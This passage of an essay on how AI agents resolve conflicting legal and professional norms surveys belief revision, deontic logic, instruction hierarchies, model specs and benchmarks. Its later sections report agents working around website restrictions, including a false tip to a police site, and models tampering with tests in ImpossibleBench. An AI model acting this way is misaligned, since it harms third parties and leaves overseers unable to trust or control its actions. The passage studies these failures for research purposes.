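Revision and merging can both produce a consistent set of obligations. The strongest objection to using belief revision for conflicts between contexts is that changing an agent's database does not change the law. The agent may correct its own mistakes, and its firm may change the firm's policies. But if the agent removes a valid court order from its list of norms, the order still binds the firm, and the agent is now wrong about its legal position.

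A designer might try to prevent this with *shielded* contraction, in which the agent can never give up certain statements. Shielding the court order would stop the agent from deleting it to restore consistency, but also from deleting it after discovering that it was forged, because the shield applies whatever the reason for deletion. Under a better rule, a conflict with another norm would not be grounds for removing or closing an entry. The agent could remove an entry only if there was evidence that it was mistaken, and close it only if there was evidence that someone with authority had changed the norm.

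A defender of revision can reply that the agent is changing its plan, not the law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that applying a system with conflicting norms may mean ignoring some of them, and that choosing which to ignore resembles choosing what to remove in a contraction. An agent could keep every reported norm in one list and contract only a second list, which it acts on. This answers the objection as long as the agent treats the second list as a decision about what to do and still discloses the breach. The choice of norms for that list still needs a justification, which AGM leaves to the selection function.

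Another reply is that people change the law without repealing anything, by interpreting it. Maranhão and colleagues discuss whether police with a search order may read messages stored on a phone. In 2014 Brazil's Superior Court of Justice classed such messages as communication, so the police needed an interception order. In 2016 it classed them as stored data, which a search order covers. The US Supreme Court decided a similar case about searches during an arrest, *Riley v. California* (2014), and made an exception for the digital contents of phones. In the records case, a lawyer might argue that filing the record under seal does not count as disclosing it. The agent can suggest that reading, but the court and the regulator do not have to accept it.

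The agent could also keep the norms unchanged and revise their ranking. *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences* studies changes to the priorities between rules, an approach that suits someone who cannot change the rules. The confidentiality duty would stay in the database even if the court order defeated it. But ranking a norm below all its rivals can affect the agent's conduct as much as deleting it would, so a new ranking also needs authorization.

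Finally, the agent can ask someone with the power to change the norms. The court can modify its order, and the client can consent to disclosure. This is often the best option, though it doesn't help if the deadline comes before the answer. Once the answer arrives, the agent only needs to update its beliefs about the norms in the ordinary way.

### Norms that depend on what the agent believes

Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, propose a way to choose an action while keeping every norm in force, including those the agent breaks. ("Doxastic" means "about belief".) Their logic allows an action to be both obligatory and forbidden without contradiction. The designer gives each norm a weight, and the agent chooses the action with the lowest total weight of violations.

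An agent's beliefs affect which norms it thinks apply. Suppose an autonomous car must move right when an emergency vehicle approaches, with weight 1, and must not move right when a cyclist is there, with weight 2. The car knows that an ambulance is coming but doesn't know whether there is a cyclist. Moving right could violate the norm with weight 2, while staying put violates the norm with weight 1. Because the car assumes the worst case, it stays put. If there is no cyclist, moving right would have violated neither norm, so staying put was the best choice given the car's beliefs but not given the facts.

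Engesser and Ciabattoni avoid this mismatch by writing the norms in terms of belief. The car must move right if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist, and must not move right if it can't rule one out. The two norms can no longer conflict. Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the best choice according to the agent's beliefs is also the best choice according to the facts if all the norms are stated in this way, the agent has settled beliefs about which norms exist, and its beliefs are true. A program can then find that choice with existing software for weighted optimization problems, although they have not yet implemented or tested this.

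The exact wording of a norm's condition matters. A rule against moving right if the car *believes* there is a cyclist would not apply to a car that had never checked. Similarly, a rule against disclosing records the agent *believes* to be confidential would reward the agent for not checking, while a rule that applies whenever the agent *cannot rule out* confidentiality gives it a reason to find out.

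Rewriting norms in this way removes conflicts that come from uncertainty, but in the records case the agent already knows all the relevant facts. The logic allows obligations only about single actions, so the data protection rule has to become "if the record is not redacted, do not produce it". If every norm has weight 1, the four options have total penalties of 2, 2, 1 and 2, as in the merging table. Tripling the weights of the court's demands gives the same totals as tripling its votes. Whether the agent obeys the court therefore depends on the designer's weights, but the result at least shows which norms the agent has broken.

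### How language models revise what they have learned

AGM assumes that an agent has a definite set of statements to revise. A language model has no such set, so it is unclear whether the theory applies. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) propose measuring how strongly a model believes something by the probabilities it assigns to the next word. They argue that coherence requirements apply to some language models but not others.

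If a law changes after training, developers can try to edit the model. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024), Hase and colleagues identify twelve open problems with this approach. One is that nobody has a general way to determine what else should change when a fact is edited. To test this, they built an artificial set of facts for which they could calculate how an ideal reasoner would adjust its beliefs. The language model they edited fell short of that standard. A model with this kind of error could correctly report that a law was repealed but still give advice based on it.

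How well a model adopts a new belief depends on the editing method. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues (2025) tested whether models used an implanted fact in related problems and kept to it when challenged. Instructions in the prompt and direct edits to the model's internals did poorly. Training on many generated documents that presented the fact as true often worked well, except when the fact contradicted basic knowledge about the world.

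A developer can store norms in a separate database, with their sources and dates, instead of editing the model. The model still has to work out what follows from a new entry. Wilie and colleagues (2024) tested a similar skill with a dataset called Belief-R. In one type of problem, a model is told that a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to write, and that she has one. It should conclude that she will study late. It is then told that she will study late if the library stays open. Since the library might close, the model should withdraw its conclusion. In other problems, the new information gives her another reason to study, so the conclusion should stand.

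About 30 models generally did poorly, and those that were better at withdrawing conclusions often withdrew them when they should not have. These models are more than two years old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the two kinds of error are still worth testing separately. A legal agent that never withdraws a conclusion will follow repealed laws, and one that withdraws conclusions too readily may drop a court order because someone mentioned a different norm.

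## What language-model agents do when norms conflict

Most AI agents in use in late 2026 are language models that follow written instructions without a formal ranking of rules. They get their norms as text from training, a message from the business that deploys them, users' requests, and the documents and web pages they read while working. To handle the records case, such an agent first has to work out which of these texts it must follow.

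### How developers order the sources of norms

OpenAI publishes its rules for GPT models in the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. Every instruction has one of five levels of authority, and when instructions conflict, the one with the higher level prevails. Root rules are the highest level. They come only from the Model Spec itself, and neither businesses nor users can override them. System rules, which also come from OpenAI, are second. Next are the instructions of the "developer", the business that builds a product on the model, then those of the user, and finally guidelines, which are weak defaults. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the previous one and found this order essentially unchanged. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* says that a model should follow the spirit of a higher instruction as well as its letter.

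The constitution that Anthropic released for its Claude models in January 2026 relies less on levels. It contains a few absolute prohibitions, and otherwise the model is meant to weigh considerations against one another, generally putting safety and ethics ahead of helpfulness.

| Source of norms | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Company that made the model | Root and system rules, which nobody below can override | Absolute prohibitions, plus guidance that the model weighs |
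| Business that deploys it | Prevails over the user, within OpenAI's limits | Like a fairly trusted employer, who may not turn the model against users |
| User | Can change defaults | Like a fairly trusted member of the public |
| Law | A root-level concern | One consideration among several, and part of acting like a good professional |
| Custom | A default | Part of the model's general judgement |

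In the records case, the law firm is the "developer" and one of its lawyers is the user. The court is neither, so its order reaches the agent as a document. Under the 2025 versions of the Model Spec, a document has no authority unless someone in the hierarchy grants it. The order still matters because root rules exist partly to stop a model from violating applicable laws. But the data protection rule is also an applicable law, and Mowshowitz notes that the new text puts more emphasis at root level on not exposing personal information. The two norms therefore conflict at the same level.

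The confidentiality duty is harder to classify. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists professional norms under "care", one of the spec's five values, and describes following social norms as a default. A model may rank the duty below the court order if it classifies the duty as a professional norm, but may treat the two as equal if it classifies the duty as legal because the state enforces it. The result could depend on a classification that nobody designed to resolve such conflicts.

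*Introducing the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2024) acknowledges that whether something is legal can depend on where the developer and the user are. In the April 2025 version of the spec, OpenAI (2025) told models to default to inaction when two of the highest-level rules conflicted. This is sensible when both rules are prohibitions, as most rules at that level were, because a model that does nothing violates neither. But in the records case, doing nothing means withholding the record, which breaches the court order.

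Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct has a similar gap. The 37-page document is about keeping humans in control and is meant to guide models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It covers the company's in-house models (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that a model must fail a task rather than work around a rule. For example, if a firm tells its agent to download court filings and the court's website bars automated access, the agent should report that it could not do the job. But this requirement doesn't make clear what a model should do when failing the task is itself a violation.

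Mowshowitz complains that many of the Model Spec's new examples teach little about hard cases because several considerations already support their answers. Models also may not do what the documents ask. OpenAI writes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out.

### Whether models keep to the order

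Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, gave six models simple writing tasks with two incompatible constraints. One was in the system message, where a business puts its instructions, and the other was in the user's message. For example, one might ask for an answer in English and the other for one in French. A program could check which constraint the answer met, so scoring did not require anyone's judgement. Even the best model followed the system message in fewer than half of the conflicts. Models also tended to favour certain kinds of constraint regardless of which message contained them.

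The researchers then attributed the two instructions to people of different rank or expertise, or to a majority and a minority. These social cues affected the models more than the difference between system and user messages did. This matters for an agent that reads a firm's email, because anyone can sign a message as the senior partner.

*IHEval* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness using 3,538 examples from nine tasks. The best open-weight model resolved only 48 per cent of the conflicts correctly.

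These models are now old, and later training has helped. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), OpenAI researchers trained GPT-5 Mini on conflicts between instructions from different levels, which raised its average score on 16 tests from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. So a model can learn to rank the people who instruct it. The records case requires something other than ranking, because the hierarchy always determines the right answer in these tests, but no hierarchy ranks the court above the regulator.

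### When two principles have equal rank

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) studied conflicts that a hierarchy does not settle. They took pairs of values from a list of more than 3,000 and had language models write requests that set the values in each pair against each other. For example, a request for advice on charging different prices in different regions can set a company's profits against fairness to its customers. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request, and the researchers scored how strongly each answer favoured each value.

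In more than 70,000 scenarios, the models' answers diverged substantially. Some of this was expected because the four companies want different things from their models. Comparing five OpenAI models that share one specification was more informative. In the scenarios where these models disagreed most, frequent violations of that specification by all five were 5 to 13 times as likely. The researchers traced many of these cases to principles that contradicted each other or were ambiguous.

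They also asked three other models to judge whether answers complied with the specification. The judges agreed only moderately, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. If capable readers cannot agree on what a rulebook requires, more training on it will not make behaviour consistent unless someone rewrites the rule or at least decides which reading is right.

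A law firm could likewise give the records case to several models, or to one model many times, and treat disagreement as a sign that its instructions do not determine an answer. Agreement would be weaker evidence that they do, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistake.

### The word "must"

An agent cannot rank norms correctly if it misidentifies them. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) tested whether words such as "must" and "ought to" lead models to see obligations that are not there. They used 445 sentences about duties and 445 about everyday matters, with and without such words. GPT-4o classed 2 per cent of the everyday sentences as expressing an obligation without these words and 98 per cent with them. "Have to" had a weaker effect than "must" across the models tested.

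People are also sensitive to these words, but less so. In a comparison that used a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (a clear obligation), the average ratings were:

| Sentences | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday, without "must" or similar | 1.90 | 0.10 |
| Everyday, with it | 3.33 | 4.90 |
| About duties, without it | 3.11 | 0.30 |
| About duties, with it | 4.17 | 4.95 |

In the main version of the question, Park and colleagues asked whether a sentence was "deontic", and a sentence containing "must" arguably is, whatever its subject. But the effect persisted when they asked whether the sentence was an obligation, or whether it mandated compliance in all cases.

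The third row is as important for legal work as the second. GPT-4o mostly failed to recognise duties that lacked the usual words, and laws often impose duties without them, for instance by making an act an offence. An agent with this bias could count "you must reply today" in a salesman's email as a norm and overlook a criminal prohibition. Park and colleagues recommend giving the model worked examples that include the reasoning. Asking it to reason without examples may not help, because it can cite the word "must" as its reason. GPT-4o is well behind current models, so a developer would have to repeat the test before relying on these figures.

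### Customs and private information

*NormAd* (Rao and colleagues, 2024) tests models' knowledge of etiquette with about 2,600 short stories set in 75 countries. For each story, a model has to decide whether someone's behaviour is socially acceptable in that country. Even when given the relevant rule, the best model was right 81.8 per cent of the time, compared with 95.6 per cent for people. Models did particularly badly on stories about giving gifts, and they recognised acceptable behaviour more easily than violations.

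A model can also know a custom and still fail to act on it. *Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents* (Qiu et al., 2024) tested models with requests that would break a social norm and with misleading web content. The models did much better when answering questions than when working as agents on shopping sites and discussion forums. As agents, they showed awareness of the norm in fewer than 10 per cent of cases and violated norms in more than 40 per cent.

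In each of these stories, only one culture's rule applies. Neither test covers a meeting like the one in the gift example, where two customs conflict, so a model could score perfectly on both tests and still have no method for resolving such a conflict.

Privacy tests come close to measuring how agents handle conflicting norms, because whether an agent may share a fact depends on who is asking and why. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) gives models invented profiles, each with more than 100 facts about a person, then asks them to do tasks such as writing to someone on that person's behalf. A medical condition might belong in a letter to an insurer but not in one to a landlord. GPT-5's rate of inappropriate sharing rose from 0.1 per cent after one task to 9.6 per cent after 40, because separate lapses accumulated. Running the same prompts five times raised the rate to 25.1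 per cent, because the model revealed different facts each time.

Telling the models to be careful about privacy did not solve the problem, because they tended to share everything or nothing. In the records case, such a model might refuse to tell the court even that the record exists. Training seems to work better than a warning. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Lan et al., 2025) reports that training on only about 700 artificial examples reduced inappropriate sharing while preserving performance on the task.

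Very few tests seem to involve an agent bound by two legal systems or two professional codes at once. In Posner and Saran's experiment, a choice-of-law rule always selected one state's law. A useful test of the records case would vary which norm came first in the prompt, which one contained the word "must" and who was asking. These changes don't alter the law, so a model whose answer changed with them would not be reasoning from the norms.

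### Agents that work around a restriction

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

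We can describe these cases as conflicts between a task and a rule from outside the chain of command. The person who sets the task has authority over the agent, but the website's owner does not, and the agent sees the owner's notice barring some action as more text on a page. A model that has learned to rank instructions by who gives them could treat the notice as an obstacle, even though it may express a legal prohibition. This explanation is only a possible one, but it suggests that training on instruction hierarchies will not be enough by itself.

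The October 2026 Model Spec addresses some of these issues for OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz reports a new statement in it that a model should not get around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly. Under another rule, the model should treat side effects as real even if the task looks like a test, which is relevant because some of Anthropic's incidents happened during evaluations. However, OpenAI moved the rule about controlling side effects from root level to user level. A user can now waive it, even though the people harmed by side effects are often third parties who have no say in that decision.

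*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models work around a restriction. The researchers altered coding tasks so that the written specification contradicted the automatic tests. A model could then pass only by violating the specification, for example by giving the wrong answer the tests required or tampering with the tests. In one version, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time.

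In another version, the researchers let the models stop and flag the problem for a person. GPT-5's rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent. The models now had an acceptable way to leave the task unfinished, though they understood the conflict no better. Microsoft's rule about failing a task is likely to work better if an agent's tools include such an option and it is also instructed to fail when necessary.

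### Building agents to follow the law

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that developers design agents to refuse to break the law, even if the people they work for order them to. They consider this most urgent in government. An official who wants to break the law usually needs other people's help, and some of those people may refuse. An agent that obeyed every order would remove that check.

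O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law place duties directly on AI agents, so that an agent itself could be said to have broken the law. Agents could have these duties without having any rights. Statutes wouldn't need to be translated into code, because language models can read them as written. O'Keefe and colleagues want the duties to cover a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law, at least where the stakes are high.

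This partly answers the question of which law an agent should follow, but it selects laws by subject, not by country. An agent that follows only criminal law can still face conflicts, because the French law in the *Aérospatiale* case was a criminal one, and defying an American court's order can also be a crime.

A developer could add a rule that the agent follows the law of the country where its operator is based. The agent would then always have an answer, but operators could pick which law applies by changing where they are based. A rule that the agent must comply with every applicable law would avoid that loophole, but the agent could not satisfy it in the records case. It would also bind agents to the laws of repressive governments wherever those governments claimed jurisdiction.

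A duty to refuse illegal actions tends to favour prohibitions, just as a default to inaction does. Under this duty, the agent must not disclose the record in breach of the data protection rule, but it has less guidance on a court order that requires it to act. The proposal is still useful in simpler cases, where an agent's employer wants something that the only applicable law forbids. For cross-border cases, it needs the choice-of-law rules and comity factors that courts use, and a person to apply them where they leave room for judgement.

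### Giving the norms to a separate program

With prompting, a developer puts the norms in the agent's instructions and relies on the model to apply them. In a hybrid design, a separate program checks each action the model proposes against explicit rules before the action takes effect. Olson and colleagues' guard rails and Waldner and colleagues' robot planner both work this way.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is a small language for writing such rules. Each rule specifies an event that triggers it, the conditions to check and what to do if they hold, such as blocking the action or asking the user. For example, a firm could have the program ask a lawyer whenever the agent tries to send a file containing client data to an outside address. The program makes this check even if the model overlooks the rule or an email causes the model to ignore its instructions.

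The results depended heavily on who wrote the rules:

| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Agents that write and run code, rules written by people | Prevented more than 90% of unsafe runs |
| The same setting, rules written by OpenAI's o1 | Identified 87.26% of risky code |
| Simulated self-driving cars, rules written by people | Full compliance |
| The same setting, rules written by o1 | Prevented lawbreaking in 5 of 8 scenarios |

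*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses a model to extract rules from policy documents and a probabilistic reasoner to combine the relevant ones and judge each action. It was 11.3 per cent more accurate on average than earlier safeguards and caught 90.1 per cent of violations. It also needed 64.7 per cent fewer calls to a language model.

None of these experiments measures performance on norms from different legal systems that contradict each other. They support a narrower claim, that checking actions outside the model makes it follow known rules more reliably. A hybrid design for the records case might work as follows:

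1. The model reads the court order, the data protection rule and the professional code, and proposes an entry for each norm with its source, its conditions and the passage it comes from.
2. A lawyer checks the entries. Without this step, the model could add a salesman's "must" to the rulebook or miss a duty in plain wording.
3. A defeasible reasoner compares the norms. With no ranking between the court order and the confidentiality duty, it reaches no conclusion about production but keeps the duty to log.
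4. The program blocks the tool that sends files until a lawyer enters a decision, and stores the defeated norm with the lawyer's name and reasons.

The third step keeps conflicting norms from implying arbitrary obligations, and it gives the same result however persuasively someone phrases a request. The second step takes a lot of resources, and the fourth can fail if the model misdescribes its action. For instance, the model might put a detailed summary of the record in an ordinary email, which the program would let through unless its definition of "produce" covered summaries.

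### When to stop or ask a person

An agent is clearly right to stop when a restriction blocks its task and leaving the task undone does no harm. It is also right to stop before an irreversible action if the norms do not settle whether the action is allowed. For example, a firm can still produce a record the day after withholding it, but it cannot undo a disclosure. Anthropic's constitution similarly says that when agents work alone for long periods, a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action.

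Stopping can have serious consequences. Waldner and colleagues' robot reached its goal in only 66.2 per cent of runs, partly because it had to stay still after some breaches. In legal work, stopping can put the firm in breach once a deadline passes. An agent should therefore ask as soon as it detects the conflict, and carry on with any work the conflict does not affect. In the records case, it can preserve the record, keep the log and prepare both the unredacted copy and an objection to the order while it waits.

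Questions also use up people's attention. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of permission requests. Many of those requests were probably harmless, but someone who approves nearly everything may stop reading them. Anthropic therefore built a classifier that approves routine actions and blocks suspicious ones. It mistakenly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions, but it missed 17 per cent of a small set of real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

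A firm can limit how often an agent asks questions by having it ask only about conflicts that no rule or earlier decision settles. If a lawyer has already decided that a certain kind of order prevails over a certain policy, the agent can apply that decision to the next case and record that it did so. It should ask again if the new case differs on a point that mattered to the decision.

The person the agent asks also needs the authority to answer. A user can settle a conflict between two of their own instructions, but cannot release the firm from a court order. For many conflicts, the right person is a lawyer who can contact the client or the court. The agent should not ask the opposing party, or anyone else who would learn confidential information from the question.

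A good question includes the conflicting norms and their sources, the options, what each option would violate and when the decision is due. Someone who doesn't know about the confidentiality duty may quickly say yes to "May I send this file?" The question should also include what the agent will do if nobody replies. Someone at the firm has to choose that default in advance, because even without a reply, the agent will either produce the record by the deadline or miss it.
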